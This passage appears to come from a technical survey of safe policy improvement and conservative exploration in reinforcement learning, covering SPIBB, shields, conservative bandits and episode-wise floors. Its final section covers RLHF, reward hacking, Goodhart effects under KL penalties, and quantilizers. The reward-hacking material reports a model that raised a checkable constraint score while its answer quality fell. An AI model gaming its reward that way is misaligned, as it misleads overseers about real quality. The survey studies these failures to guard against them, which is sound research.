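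The baseline can differ from the policy that produced the recordings. For example, suppose an agent starts in the middle of a row of five cells, with a reward of 0.1 in the leftmost cell and 1 in the rightmost. All recorded episodes go left, while the baseline always goes right. A method that stays close to the data would learn to go left and earn 0.1. In ARMOR, the adversary can pick a model in which going right gives a high reward, because the recordings don't rule it out. A policy that goes left would earn much less than the baseline in that model, so the learned policy goes right too.

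The proof is the same as for Petrik and colleagues' exact solution. The baseline is one of the available policies and scores 0 against itself, so the best policy scores at least 0. The guarantee requires that the class of models contain the true one and that the limit on the fit be loose enough to keep it. A limit looser than necessary may reduce the learned policy's improvement, but the guarantee still holds. The guarantee applies to an exact solution, which alternating updates of neural networks only approximate. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' experiments, ARMOR performed competitively with leading methods on standard benchmarks.

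### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

Laroche and colleagues use a simpler rule called safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB). They count how often each action was recorded in each state. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy must take that action in that state with the same probability as the baseline. The remaining probability goes to whichever other action has the highest estimated value.

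In one example, a state has three actions and the threshold is 20. Most of the recordings came from an older controller that rarely took the third action, so the counts don't match the baseline's probabilities.

| Action | Baseline's probability | Count | Estimated value | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 60 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 40 | 7 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 3 | 9 | 0.2 |

The third action keeps its probability of 0.2. The other 0.8 goes to the second action, which is the better of the two well-recorded ones. If the estimates are right, the average value in this state rises from 6.4 to 7.4. A policy trained without the rule would always take the third action, based on three observations. The rule also prevents the new policy from dropping the third action if those three observations happen to be bad.

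SPIBB applies this rule in every state, recomputes the values under the new policy and repeats until nothing changes. The resulting policy differs from the baseline only in how it divides probability among actions that the recordings cover well. If the threshold is high enough, the estimates for those actions are accurate, and so is the predicted improvement.

A variant lets the new policy take rare actions less often than the baseline, but never more often. If the third action had an estimated value of 1, the variant would drop it and give the second action the full probability. The variant loses the formal guarantee, because the action's three bad results may be bad luck. It still usually did better than the original in Laroche and colleagues' tests, apparently because a decent baseline tends to favour good actions, so the actions it rarely takes are often poor. The original did slightly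 better when a random policy had produced the recordings.

One of these tests used a grid of 25 cells, where the baseline averaged 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. Laroche and colleagues repeated the procedure, from generating recordings to evaluating the new policy, 100,000 times. Ordinary training on the estimated model beat the baseline on average, but the worst 1 percent of its policies did much worse, sometimes even with large datasets. Some actions were so rare in the recordings that one or two lucky results could make them look excellent. The worst 1 percent of SPIBB's policies matched or beat the baseline in every setting except low thresholds combined with recordings of only 10 episodes.

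Copying the baseline is most useful when the baseline is good. In randomly generated environments with a strong baseline, only the two SPIBB methods avoided serious losses in the worst 1 percent of runs. With a weak baseline, ordinary training was safe and performed better on average, and SPIBB was too cautious until it had more data.

The rule requires the baseline's action probabilities. An operator who has only the recordings can estimate them from the recorded actions. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) studies this approach. This works if the baseline produced the recordings. In the example above, the counts would give an estimate of 0.03 for the third action's probability instead of 0.2.

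### How much data the guarantee requires

To guarantee a tolerance of ζ in advance, SPIBB needs a threshold of

N = 32 · V² / (ζ² · (1 − γ)²) · log(2 · |S| · |A| · 2^|S| / δ),

where V is the largest total reward possible, ignoring its sign. In the 25-cell grid, V is 1, γ is 0.95 and there are 4 actions. With ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 33 million observations of an action in a state before the new policy may change its probability. No realistic dataset would reach this threshold, so SPIBB would return the baseline unchanged.

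Laroche and colleagues therefore treat the threshold as a setting to tune, and mostly used values between 5 and 20. The theorem still applies, but the tolerance is now whatever the threshold implies:

ζ = 4V / (1 − γ) · √( (2/N) · log(2 · |S| · |A| · 2^|S| / δ) ) − predicted improvement.

At a threshold of 20, the first term is 128, so the formal guarantee only limits the loss to about 127. Total rewards in the grid lie between 0 and 1, so no policy could lose more than 1, and the guarantee is too loose to be useful. The evidence for safety at these thresholds comes from the experiments.

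The formula is this demanding partly because small errors in the model build up over an episode. The factor 1/(1 − γ)² alone is 400 at γ = 0.95. The term 2^|S| arises because the proof allows for an action leading to any set of states.

*More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) reduces this last part. Its proof replaces each step that has many possible outcomes with a chain of two-outcome steps. If an action can lead to states 1, 2 or 3, the chain first settles whether it leads to state 1 and, if not, whether it leads to state 2 or 3. Estimating a two-way choice takes far less data than estimating a whole distribution. The chain exists only in the proof, so SPIBB itself doesn't change.

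The logarithm in the formula then becomes log(8 · |S|² · |A|² / δ). For 1,000 states and 4 actions, it falls from 705 to 22, so the same guarantee needs about a thirtieth of the data. For the 25-cell grid, the data requirement falls less, from 33 million observations to 18 million. Wienhöft and colleagues also derive a tighter bound from the exact distribution of two-way outcomes, but neither bound gives a useful guarantee at thresholds such as 20.

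### Sharing observations between states

An operator who knows which actions have the same probabilities needs less data, even if the probabilities themselves are unknown. If a robot's wheels slip equally often on each of 50 tiles, three observations on each tile give 150 observations of the same slip probability. In *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025) pool such observations before applying SPIBB's threshold.

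They also remove some actions before looking at the data. If one action's best possible result is worse than another's worst possible result, no optimal policy takes the first action. This requires knowing which states can follow each action. A more exact version uses a solver for logical formulas, but it was too slow to be practical. One solver took six hours to determine that a single action in a single state could not be removed, and another had not finished after twelve hours.

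Engelen and colleagues ran 1,024 repetitions in each of five simulated environments. Pooling cut the data needed by more than a factor of 100 in a grid world and in rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent. Removing actions had a similar effect in two other environments, including Taxi, where a cab collects and delivers a passenger. Both methods applied in Taxi, and together they gave the largest gain.

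With pooling, one wrong estimate affects every state that shares it. In three of the environments, some of the worst runs fell below the baseline, and they fell further with pooling than without it. In rock-paper-scissors, raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 reduced the problem.

Engelen and colleagues note that all of these losses were within the tolerance ζ, but the tolerances are wide. In rock-paper-scissors, ζ was 41.36 at a threshold of 200 and 19.09 at 1,000. If each of the game's 20 rounds is worth between −1 and 1, the returns of two policies can differ by at most 40, so no loss could exceed the first tolerance. In Taxi, ζ was about 2,895.

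### When there are too many states to count

If states are continuous, such as positions and speeds, the same state hardly ever occurs twice, so nearly every count is 0 or 1. Laroche and colleagues replace the counts with a measure of how many similar states the recordings contain. They tested this on a simulated helicopter with nine actions, using a neural network to estimate values. Without the SPIBB rule, training produced policies that were worse than the baseline on average. With the rule and a threshold of 8 or more, both the average and the worst 10 percent of runs were better than the baseline. The theorem doesn't cover this version, because the same action may have different effects in similar states.

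*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) extends the theory to large state spaces, but for an agent that collects new data as it learns. The baseline for each update is the policy just before it. A neural network compresses the state and predicts rewards and next states. The theorem limits how much an update can reduce average reward if the predictions are accurate on the old policy's data and the new policy stays close to the old one. For each action, the ratio of the new probability to the old one must stay below 1/γ.

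These conditions are strict when γ is close to 1. At γ = 0.99, an update can raise an action's probability from 0.5 to at most about 0.505. Suppose the largest ratio is 1.005, episodes last 1,000 steps, and the network predicts next states perfectly but misjudges rewards by an average of 0.00001. The theorem then allows a loss of about 3 in a single update. The allowed losses add up, so after 100 updates the policy could be about 300 below the original baseline without violating any individual guarantee.

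The practical algorithm, DeepSPI, discourages large changes with a penalty instead of forbidding them. The penalty comes from PPO, a widely used training algorithm, but DeepSPI also applies it to the prediction network's errors. Delgrange and colleagues compared the two algorithms in a maze with two branches that look equivalent under the old policy. A certain move earns a large reward at the end of one branch but incurs a much larger loss at the end of the other. PPO's network treated the two ends as the same state, so the agent avoided the move in both and earned about 4.8. DeepSPI distinguished them and earned about 8. Across 57 Atari games with added randomness, DeepSPI matched or beat PPO overall.

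### Removing dangerous actions first

SPIBB copies the baseline where data are scarce, including the baseline's dangerous actions. A shield can remove these by blocking any action that carries too high a risk of reaching an unsafe state. Shields usually require a known model of the environment, but *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) shows how to compute a shield from recorded data. The operator has to specify which states are unsafe, which are targets, and which can follow each action.

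The method first puts an interval around the estimated probability of each transition. With 1,000 transitions and an overall failure probability of 0.1, an action observed 100 times has intervals of ±0.22, while the intervals for an action observed three times rule out almost nothing. For each action, the method then calculates the chance of reaching a target without passing through an unsafe state, assuming the least favourable probabilities within the intervals and the safest choices afterwards. It blocks the action unless this chance is above 1 − θ, where θ is the risk the operator accepts.

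The baseline has to obey the shield too. If the shield blocks the third action in the earlier example, that action's probability of 0.2 is split equally between the other two, which gives 0.6 and 0.4. SPIBB then improves on this shielded baseline, so any guarantee is relative to the shielded version, which may earn less than the original. In the example, the average falls from 6.4 to 5.8 before SPIBB makes any improvement.

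The shield's own guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ, but it applies to each action separately and doesn't account for risks already taken, so the risk per episode can exceed θ. Suppose θ is 0.2 and an action has a 19 percent chance of immediate disaster, after which a completely safe route is available. The shield permits the action. If the policy takes a similar risk three times in an episode, the chance of disaster is 1 − 0.81³, or about 47 percent.

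Galesloot and colleagues tested the combination in four simulated environments, with 1,000 runs of each experiment and SPIBB thresholds between 3 and 7. The shield helped most when data were scarce. In a maze with two moving ghosts and about 118,000 states, the average of the worst 1 percent of runs with the shield was higher than the average of all runs without it, at every dataset size. In a grid with holes in the ice, shielded policies learned from small datasets avoided the holes but never reached the goal. With more data, shielded policies did as well as unshielded ones.

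In the randomly generated environments, the shielded policies still had slightly negative average rewards when data were scarce, which means they sometimes reached unsafe states. Many actions in these environments carry some risk of ending in a trap. When no action in a state meets the limit, the method permits the safest one and any others that are almost as safe. This lets the agent continue, but the guarantee no longer applies.

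## Can an agent explore without falling below its baseline?

An agent can explore and still keep its expected reward above a fixed share of the baseline's, provided it starts with a trusted baseline and the share is less than 1. The methods in the previous section mostly learn from recorded data, but an agent that learns while acting has to try actions whose rewards it doesn't know, and some will be worse than the baseline's. In conservative exploration, the agent first builds up a margin of reward above the floor, then uses that margin to try uncertain actions.

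### Earning and spending a budget

The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit. In each round, the agent picks one of several options, called arms, and receives a random reward. Its choice doesn't affect later rewards. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) describes a company that wants to test new content for its web page but can't afford to lose more than 10 percent of its revenue at any point.

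Write μ₀ for the expected reward of the existing page, which is the baseline, and μ(i) for the expected reward of the arm used in round i. The company requires

μ(1) + … + μ(t) ≥ (1 − α) · t · μ₀, for every round t.

Here 1 − α is the retained share ρ, and the slack is zero. The budget is the left side minus the right side. A baseline round adds μ₀ to the left and (1 − α)μ₀ to the right, so the budget grows by αμ₀. If μ₀ is 1 and α is 0.1, each baseline round adds 0.1 to the budget, and an exploratory round with no reward subtracts 0.9. Nine baseline rounds offset one such exploratory round, and after these ten rounds the agent has 9, exactly the floor. Any arm worth more than 0.9 adds to the budget, so exploration becomes easier once the agent has found a good one. At α = 0.01, the agent would need 99 baseline rounds to offset one exploratory round with no reward.

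Saving up works here because, unlike in the earlier matching problems, the agent can always copy the baseline and earn the same reward.

The agent doesn't know the true expected rewards, so it has to estimate the budget. Wu and colleagues' method, Conservative UCB, computes a confidence interval for each arm and proposes the arm whose interval has the highest upper end. It then tests the proposal using the lower ends. Write λ(i) for the lower end for the arm used in round i, and λ′ for that of the proposed arm. The agent uses the proposed arm if

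λ(1) + … + λ(t − 1) + λ′ ≥ (1 − α) · t · μ₀,

and otherwise plays the baseline. For baseline rounds, λ is simply μ₀, which the company knows from experience. (If it doesn't, the agent can estimate μ₀ too, at little extra cost.)

Suppose the agent has played the baseline 30 times and a new arm 10 times, with μ₀ = 1 and α = 0.1. If the lower end of the new arm's confidence interval is 0.6, trying it again gives a total of 30 + 6 + 0.6 = 36.6. This is less than the required 0.9 × 41 = 36.9, so the agent plays the baseline. If the lower end is 0.7, the total is 37.7 and the agent may try the new arm. The test also applies the latest intervals to past rounds, so better estimates increase the budget for exploration.

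With probability at least 1 − δ, all the intervals contain the true values, and the constraint then holds in every round. The constraint applies to expected rewards, so the company may still receive less than it requires by chance.

Wu and colleagues also treat a version in which the baseline's reward is fixed and an adversary chooses the other rewards, between 0 and 1. The agent explores only if it would still meet the floor after earning nothing in that round. It is therefore certain that the total reward actually received never falls below the floor. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) also constrains the reward received.

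### What the budget costs

The learning regret in a bandit is the total expected reward lost compared with always playing the best arm. For n rounds and K alternatives to the baseline, Conservative UCB's regret is at most of order

√(n · K · L) + K · L / (αμ₀),

where L is a logarithmic factor. The first term is what ordinary UCB loses without a floor, and the second is the price of the floor. A simpler method, BudgetFirst, plays only the baseline until the budget covers everything that the learner could later lose. Its worst-case regret is about 1/(αμ₀) times UCB's, or 20 times if α is 0.1 and μ₀ is 0.5. Conservative UCB does better because it starts exploring as soon as it can pay for a single round.

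No method can avoid the added term. Wu and colleagues prove that any algorithm that meets the floor, even if only on average and only in the last round, has regret of at least order K/(αμ₀) in some environment. The term is much smaller when the baseline is nearly optimal and most alternatives are clearly bad, because the agent soon discards those alternatives and loses little by playing the baseline to build up a margin above the floor.

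### Why the agent must know something first

The agent starts with no budget. Suppose one arm is worth 1, another is worth 0, and the agent doesn't know which is which. If it picks the first arm with probability x, its expected reward is x in one case and 1 − x in the other. Both reach 1 − α only if α is at least one half. With K arms, only one of which is worth anything, α must be at least 1 − 1/K. Without prior knowledge, therefore, no algorithm can guarantee 90 percent of the good arm's expected reward from the first round.

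An agent that knows the baseline can copy it in the first round. But at α = 0, copying never adds to the budget, so without slack or further knowledge the agent can never try an arm that might be worse than the baseline. With α = 0.1, a slack of 0.9 allows one exploratory round at the start, and an arm that the operator knows to be worth at least 0.9 needs no budget. The same problem arises when the dynamics are unknown. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that nobody can certify any policy as safe without assumptions about how the system behaves.

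### From single choices to changing states

In many applications, the options differ from round to round, as when an advertiser sees a new user each time. Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, assume that an option's expected reward is a weighted sum of its known features, with unknown weights, so observing one option also provides information about others. The agent keeps a set of plausible weights and explores only if the floor would hold for the worst weights in the set.

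Testing the total reward against one set of weights is less pessimistic than adding separate lower bounds for each reward. Suppose the data show that two weights add up to 1 but not the value of each, and the agent has tried one option with each feature. The separate lower bounds would both be 0, although the two rewards must add up to 1.

Kazerouni and colleagues prove that the number of baseline rounds stays below a limit that doesn't grow with time. Apart from a logarithmic factor, this limit is proportional to 1/(Δ + αr), where r is the least that the baseline earns in a round and Δ is the smallest amount by which the best option beats it. With α = 0.1 and r = 0.5, raising Δ from 0 to 0.15 cuts the limit to a quarter. A weak baseline is easier to outperform, so the agent builds up its budget sooner, but it also gives up more reward in each baseline round.

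*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon et al., 2020) extends the idea to Markov decision processes, where returning to the baseline may not rebuild the budget immediately. For example, if an experiment has emptied a shop's shelves, the shop will need time to earn its usual profit again after it returns to its old ordering policy.

What to compare is also less obvious. Garcelon and colleagues take the sequence of policies that the agent has chosen and require its expected total reward to stay above 1 − α times the baseline's. The expectation covers the environment's randomness, and the floor holds with high probability. A floor on each policy's long-run average reward would ignore losses before the system settles down. A floor on the rewards actually received is impossible in general, because even the best policy can be unlucky. The earlier ceiling on cost at every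 step avoids this problem by comparing both policies under the same random draws, with known limits on how the system reacts.

Their algorithm, CUCRL2, runs one policy for a stretch of steps before choosing again. It finds the policy that looks best under the most favourable model consistent with the data, then evaluates it under the least favourable one. Write T for the length of a stretch, g for the pessimistic average reward per step, and h for an allowance for starting in a bad state. The agent uses the new policy if

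Σ (T · g − h) ≥ (1 − α) · (t · g_b + h_b),

where the sum includes the proposed stretch, t is the total number of steps, and g_b and h_b are the baseline's values. (The printed condition leaves out the factor 1 − α for past stretches, but the proof needs it.)

The allowances can add many baseline steps. If g_b = 1, h_b = 5 and α = 0.1, and the agent wants to try a policy with g = 0.5 and h = 3 for 10 steps, it must first follow the baseline for 165 consecutive steps. In a bandit, where both allowances are zero, 40 would be enough.

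CUCRL2's regret grows with the square root of time, the same rate as without a floor. The proof assumes that every policy eventually reaches every state, so it doesn't cover problems where mistakes can be irreversible. In a simulated stockroom for up to six items, the baseline earned 0.565 per step and the best policy 0.603. CUCRL2 met the constraint throughout, while the same learner without the test often broke it early on.

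### When every episode has its own floor

A floor on the running total lets good episodes offset terrible ones. After 90 baseline episodes worth 1 each, an agent with α = 0.1 could earn nothing in the next ten and still meet the floor. That is not enough for an operator who needs each episode to go reasonably well, such as one whose robot could damage itself while learning to walk. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) prevents this offsetting in bandits by applying the floor to each round separately.

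Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, do the same for episodes. Write V(π) for the expected total reward of policy π in one episode and γ for a minimum set below the baseline's value. They require

P( V(π_k) ≥ γ for every episode k ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here, "every episode" refers to the expected return of the policy chosen for that episode. "Zero violation" means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never chooses a policy whose expected return is below γ. The actual return in a single episode can still be far below γ.

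Since the agent can't save, it explores by mixing the baseline with an optimistic policy, which would be best if the uncertain estimates turned out favourably. Li and colleagues' simpler method, EpsMix, tosses a weighted coin before each episode to choose between the two policies. Suppose γ is 9 and the lower bounds on expected return are 9.5 for the baseline and 4.5 for the optimistic policy. The agent uses the optimistic policy with probability 0.1, because 0.1 × 4.5 + 0.9 × 9.5 = 9. If more data raise the bounds to 10 and 8, the probability rises to 0.5. Once the optimistic policy's bound reaches 9, the agent always uses it.

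With EpsMix, the constraint holds only on average over the coin toss. In one episode out of ten, the agent in the example follows a policy that may average only 4.5. StepMix, the main method, makes smaller changes. It considers policies that follow the baseline for the first h steps and the optimistic policy afterwards. For a three-step episode, the lower bounds might be:

| Steps with the baseline | Lower bound on expected return |
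|---|---|
| 3 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 9.2 |
| 1 | 8.2 |
| 0 | 4.5 |

Two baseline steps are enough to meet the minimum of 9, but one is not. StepMix mixes the policies with one and two baseline steps, which differ only at the second step. At that step, it follows the optimistic policy with probability 0.2, which lowers the bound to exactly 9. StepMix also involves chance, but an unlucky draw leaves the agent with a policy that averages at least 8.2 rather than 4.5.

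Both methods need the baseline policy but not its exact value. If even the lower bound on the baseline's value is below γ, the agent plays the baseline and collects data. The operator still has to choose γ, and setting it at 90 percent of the baseline's value requires estimating that value. Without a baseline policy, the agent can learn one from recordings of an unknown safe policy. Halving the margin between that policy's value and γ quadruples the number of recordings the theorem requires.

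For K episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions, StepMix's regret is at most of order

√(H³ · S · A · K) + H³ · S² · A + H³ · S · A · Δ₀ · (1/κ² + S/κ),

apart from logarithmic factors. Here Δ₀ is the baseline's shortfall from the best policy and κ is its margin above γ. Only the last term comes from the constraint, and it doesn't grow with K except through those factors.

In *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2021) proved a lower bound on regret for the weaker, cumulative constraint, with Δ₀/(κ(κ + Δ₀)) in place of Δ₀ · (1/κ² + S/κ). Li and colleagues say their result matches this bound up to a constant. That is true as K grows, but the ratio of the two terms is (κ + Δ₀)/κ even without the S/κ part. If Δ₀ is 3, the ratio is 4 when κ is 1 and 31 when κ is 0.1. Nobody has shown whether a floor on every episode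 has to add that much more regret than a floor on the running total.

In a small simulated problem with five states, StepMix and EpsMix both converged to the best policy without violating the constraint. A learner with no constraint also converged to the best policy, but it fell below γ in early episodes.

### Exploring from policies known to be safe

Recent work mostly limits a quantity other than the reward, such as collisions, and starts from one or more policies that are already safe. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) treats problems with too many states to list, assuming that rewards and transitions are linear in known features. The agent is given a safe policy that exceeds the required minimum by some margin. At first, its pessimistic estimates may rule out every policy, even the safe one, so it runs the safe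 policy to gather data. Once the estimates confirm that the safe policy exceeds the minimum by some margin, slightly different policies also meet the requirement, and the agent can begin exploring. The number of episodes spent on the safe policy grows only with the logarithm of the total number of episodes.

In *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow*, Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025) improve a policy in small steps and reuse data from earlier policies. They calculate how many episodes are enough for an update to a safe policy to produce another safe policy with a chosen probability. The risk adds up over many updates. If each update has a 99.9 percent chance of being safe and errors are independent, the chance that 1,000 updates are all safe is about 37 percent.

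The race-car agent of Wendl and colleagues hands over to its baseline when its pessimistic cost estimate reaches the budget. The agent learns within a model of the environment. A simulated episode ends where the baseline would take over, and the agent then receives a cautious estimate of what the baseline would still earn. It therefore learns to avoid a handover whenever it can safely earn more by itself. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages it to collect data that will later allow more actions.

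Wendl and colleagues prove that the total reward lost during learning grows more slowly than the number of episodes. Some earlier methods bounded only the final policy's loss, so the agent could perform arbitrarily badly while exploring. On five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those used to train the baseline, the agent stayed within the cost limit throughout. It also did at least as well as any other tested method that met the limit.

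*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* samples several possible models from the agent's prior knowledge and requires each new policy to meet a safety limit slightly stricter than the real one in all of them. With enough samples, at least one model is probably close to the truth. The agent must also choose policies that visit sufficiently uncertain situations, and it stops exploring when no safe policy does. The final policy is near-optimal only among policies the agent can reach from the initial safe set through a continuous series of safe policies. A robot that knows one route around a pit may never find a better one if every gradual change towards it leads through the pit.

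In two simulated balancing tasks, this method stayed within the limit and earned close to the best possible reward, while a version that checked only the average model broke the limit in both. On a real race car, it improved on its initial policy and stayed within the limit in three runs. But the theorem can require far more sampled models than the experiments used.

None of these recent methods puts a floor under the reward itself, because their limits apply to expected cost or utility.

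### The price in different settings

The constraint usually adds a separate term to the regret, and this term grows as the permitted loss shrinks.

| Setting | What stays above its floor or within its limit | Effect on regret |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Running total of expected reward | Adds order K · L / (αμ₀) |
| Bandit with adversarial rewards | Running total of reward received | Adds order K · L² / (αμ₀)² |
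| Contextual linear bandit | Running total of expected reward | Adds order 1/(Δ + αr), which doesn't grow with time |
| Decision process without episodes | Running total of expected reward | Adds a term that grows with √T |
| Decision process with episodes (StepMix) | Expected reward of each episode | Adds order Δ₀ · (1/κ² + S/κ) |
| Decision process with a separate utility (Kitamura and colleagues) | Expected utility of each episode | Multiplies the main term by 1/ξ |

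The last row is different because the best permitted policy may lie exactly on the limit. The agent must then keep a safety margin while its estimates are uncertain, so it loses some reward in every episode. When the floor applies to the reward itself, the best policy is always above it, so the constraint eventually stops mattering. Kitamura and colleagues note that every existing safe method for separate limits has the factor 1/ξ, and it is not yet known whether that factor is necessary.

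An added term can still exceed the main term for many episodes. For StepMix with five states, five actions, three steps, Δ₀ = 0.5 and κ = 0.1, the term due to the constraint is about 51,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. It is larger than the main term for roughly the first 3.8 million episodes. Halving the margin κ more than triples the constraint term.

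## What can be guaranteed when the utility is uncertain, as in language models?

A floor on measured reward protects what people want only if the measurement is accurate, and for language models it often isn't. The remaining guarantees are weaker. Most either keep the learned policy close to a trusted one, which limits how much extra harm it can do on average, or limit the average of a learned harm score.

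The methods covered so far assume that a program can compute the utility, as it can for advertising revenue or energy. No formula gives the value of an answer to a medical question, so developers have to estimate it. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, describe the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a model on good example responses. This gives the reference model, which serves as the baseline policy. People then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns a score R̂ that predicts their choices:

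P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(R̂(B) − R̂(A))).

Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. The prompt is the state, the response is the action, and an episode usually has only one step.

### When the measured reward is wrong

For example, *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on a reward for meeting constraints that a program can check. The model's constraint score rose from 22.22 to 41.44, but the quality of its responses fell from 3.98 to 2.16, and they shrank to less than a third of their former length. The trained model would easily pass a floor on the average constraint score, even at ρ = 1. Adding a bonus for responses whose likelihood under the original model lies within a set range kept quality at 4.01, but the constraint score rose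 only to 28.78.

If the error has a known limit, a measured floor does imply a true one. Suppose that measured and true utility differ by at most e on every input, for both policies. Then

true utility of π ≥ ρ · (true utility of the baseline) − s − (1 + ρ) · e.

At ρ = 0.8 and e = 1, the error adds 1.8 to the slack. But Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, found that in many realistic cases the measured reward is wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in some states. A reward model can be accurate on the reference model's typical responses but badly wrong on unusual ones, and training for a high score favours the responses it scores too highly.

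### Why a small average divergence permits rare harms

The usual countermeasure is a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

maximise E[R̂] − β · KL(π ‖ reference).

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under the learned policy to its probability under the reference, averaged over responses drawn from the learned policy. The weight β sets the strength of the penalty.

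*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact solution. The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(R̂/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the reference gives a harmful response once in every 10,000 responses, and the reward model scores it 10 points above every other response. The best policy gives that response 1.5 percent of the time at β = 2 and 69 percent of the time at β = 1. The paper also proves that the gap between training on the estimated reward and training on the true one grows as the reward model's error increases and as the penalty weakens.

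Some developers adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a target. This doesn't prevent rare harms either. If a policy raises the probability of a harm from p to p′ and otherwise acts like the reference, the divergence is

p′ · log(p′/p) + (1 − p′) · log((1 − p′)/(1 − p)).

Raising a risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 adds only 0.036 to the KL divergence, and a divergence of 1 would allow the same risk to exceed 15 percent. A KL limit therefore only loosely limits the probability of each harm, and it doesn't limit how bad the harm is.

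Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when errors are heavy-tailed, the measured reward can even rise without limit while the divergence falls towards zero. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of huge values falls more slowly than exponentially. For example, suppose the reference's responses have an error above t with probability 1/t². A policy that gives such responses with probability 10/t gains roughly 10 or more in average measured reward, while the divergence is 0.08 at t = 1,000 and 0.0013 at t = 100,000. The policy acts like the reference almost all of the time, so people get almost nothing from the extra reward.

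Light-tailed errors are less dangerous because a limit on the divergence then also limits the gain in measured reward. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, and both looked light-tailed. They also searched for text that one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, would overrate. Using the best result of this search 1 percent of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, at a divergence of 13.35. They warn that future reward models may have heavier tails. Their positive result, that true utility keeps rising as the penalty weakens, also assumes that the errors are independent of true utility, and they doubt that this assumption holds.

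All of this assumes the reference model is trustworthy, but it may only imitate trustworthy people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show why that matters in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. Suppose people would never take a certain action, but the imitation gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000 because the training data don't rule it out. A policy that copies the imitation exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people. The problem is worst in new situations, where there are many actions a cautious imitation can't rule out. Cohen and colleagues prove that, after a simple event that has never happened before, a policy can earn nearly the maximum reward while diverging little from an idealised imitation, however many human actions the imitation learned from. They propose an imitation that asks for help when it is uncertain, but nobody can yet compute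 it efficiently.

### Sampling from the reference's best responses

Limiting how much more likely each response can become gives a stronger guarantee than limiting the average divergence. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, which applies this per-response limit (summarised in MIRI's *New paper*, 2015). It ranks the reference's possible responses by estimated utility and keeps the best ones, up to a total reference probability of q. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their reference probabilities.

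Each response that it keeps becomes at most 1/q times as likely as before, and the others become impossible. So for every response y,

P(y) ≤ P_ref(y) / q.

Multiplying both sides by any non-negative cost c(y) and adding up over all responses gives

E[c] ≤ (1/q) · E_ref[c].

If the reference causes a harm once in 10,000 responses and q is 0.01, the quantilizer causes it at most once in 100. It reaches this limit only if the reward model ranks every harmful response in the top 1 percent. The quantilizer's KL divergence from the reference is log(100), or about 4.6. A KL limit of 4.6 alone would allow a policy that causes the same harm in 57 percent of responses.

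The proof doesn't use the estimated utility, so the bound holds however wrong the reward model is. It covers true harm, including kinds nobody thought to measure, and has no failure probability δ. But it limits only average harm, so a single response can still be harmful, and a factor of 100 is a lot. To keep expected harm within 25 percent above the reference's, an operator would need q = 0.8, which removes only the lowest-ranked fifth of responses. Small values of q make sense only if the reference's risk is very low.

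A program can get this guarantee without listing every possible response. It can draw 1,000 responses from the reference and pick one at random from the 10 with the highest scores. The expected cost of the pick is at most a tenth of the total cost of all 1,000 responses. On average, that tenth equals 100 times the reference's expected cost.

The same argument covers best-of-N, a common method that draws N responses and returns the one with the highest score. Its expected cost is at most N times the reference's. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) confirm that a large N leads to poor responses with high scores. They propose a variant that penalises responses the reference rarely gives. If the reward model orders most pairs of typical responses correctly, people's preference for the variant's responses provably doesn't decline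 as N grows. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) similarly lowers the scores of atypical responses, which helps if the deduction is at least as large as the reward model's error.

Long tasks weaken the quantilizer's bound. If an agent quantilizes each of 20 decisions separately at q = 0.5, a harm that depends on the whole sequence of decisions can become 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely as under the reference distribution. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and that much depends on the choice of reference distribution.

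The bound also leaves out hidden benefits. Suppose half of the reference's actions have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half a hidden cost of 100. At q = 0.5, a quantilizer might keep only the costly half. Its expected cost is then 100 instead of 50, within the promised factor of 2, but the net hidden effect falls from 0 under the reference to −100. The essay *when to use quantilization* concludes that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation of the reference has a guarantee. Quantilizers have the best guarantee available if hidden effects can only be bad.

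### When the measured reward correlates with the true one

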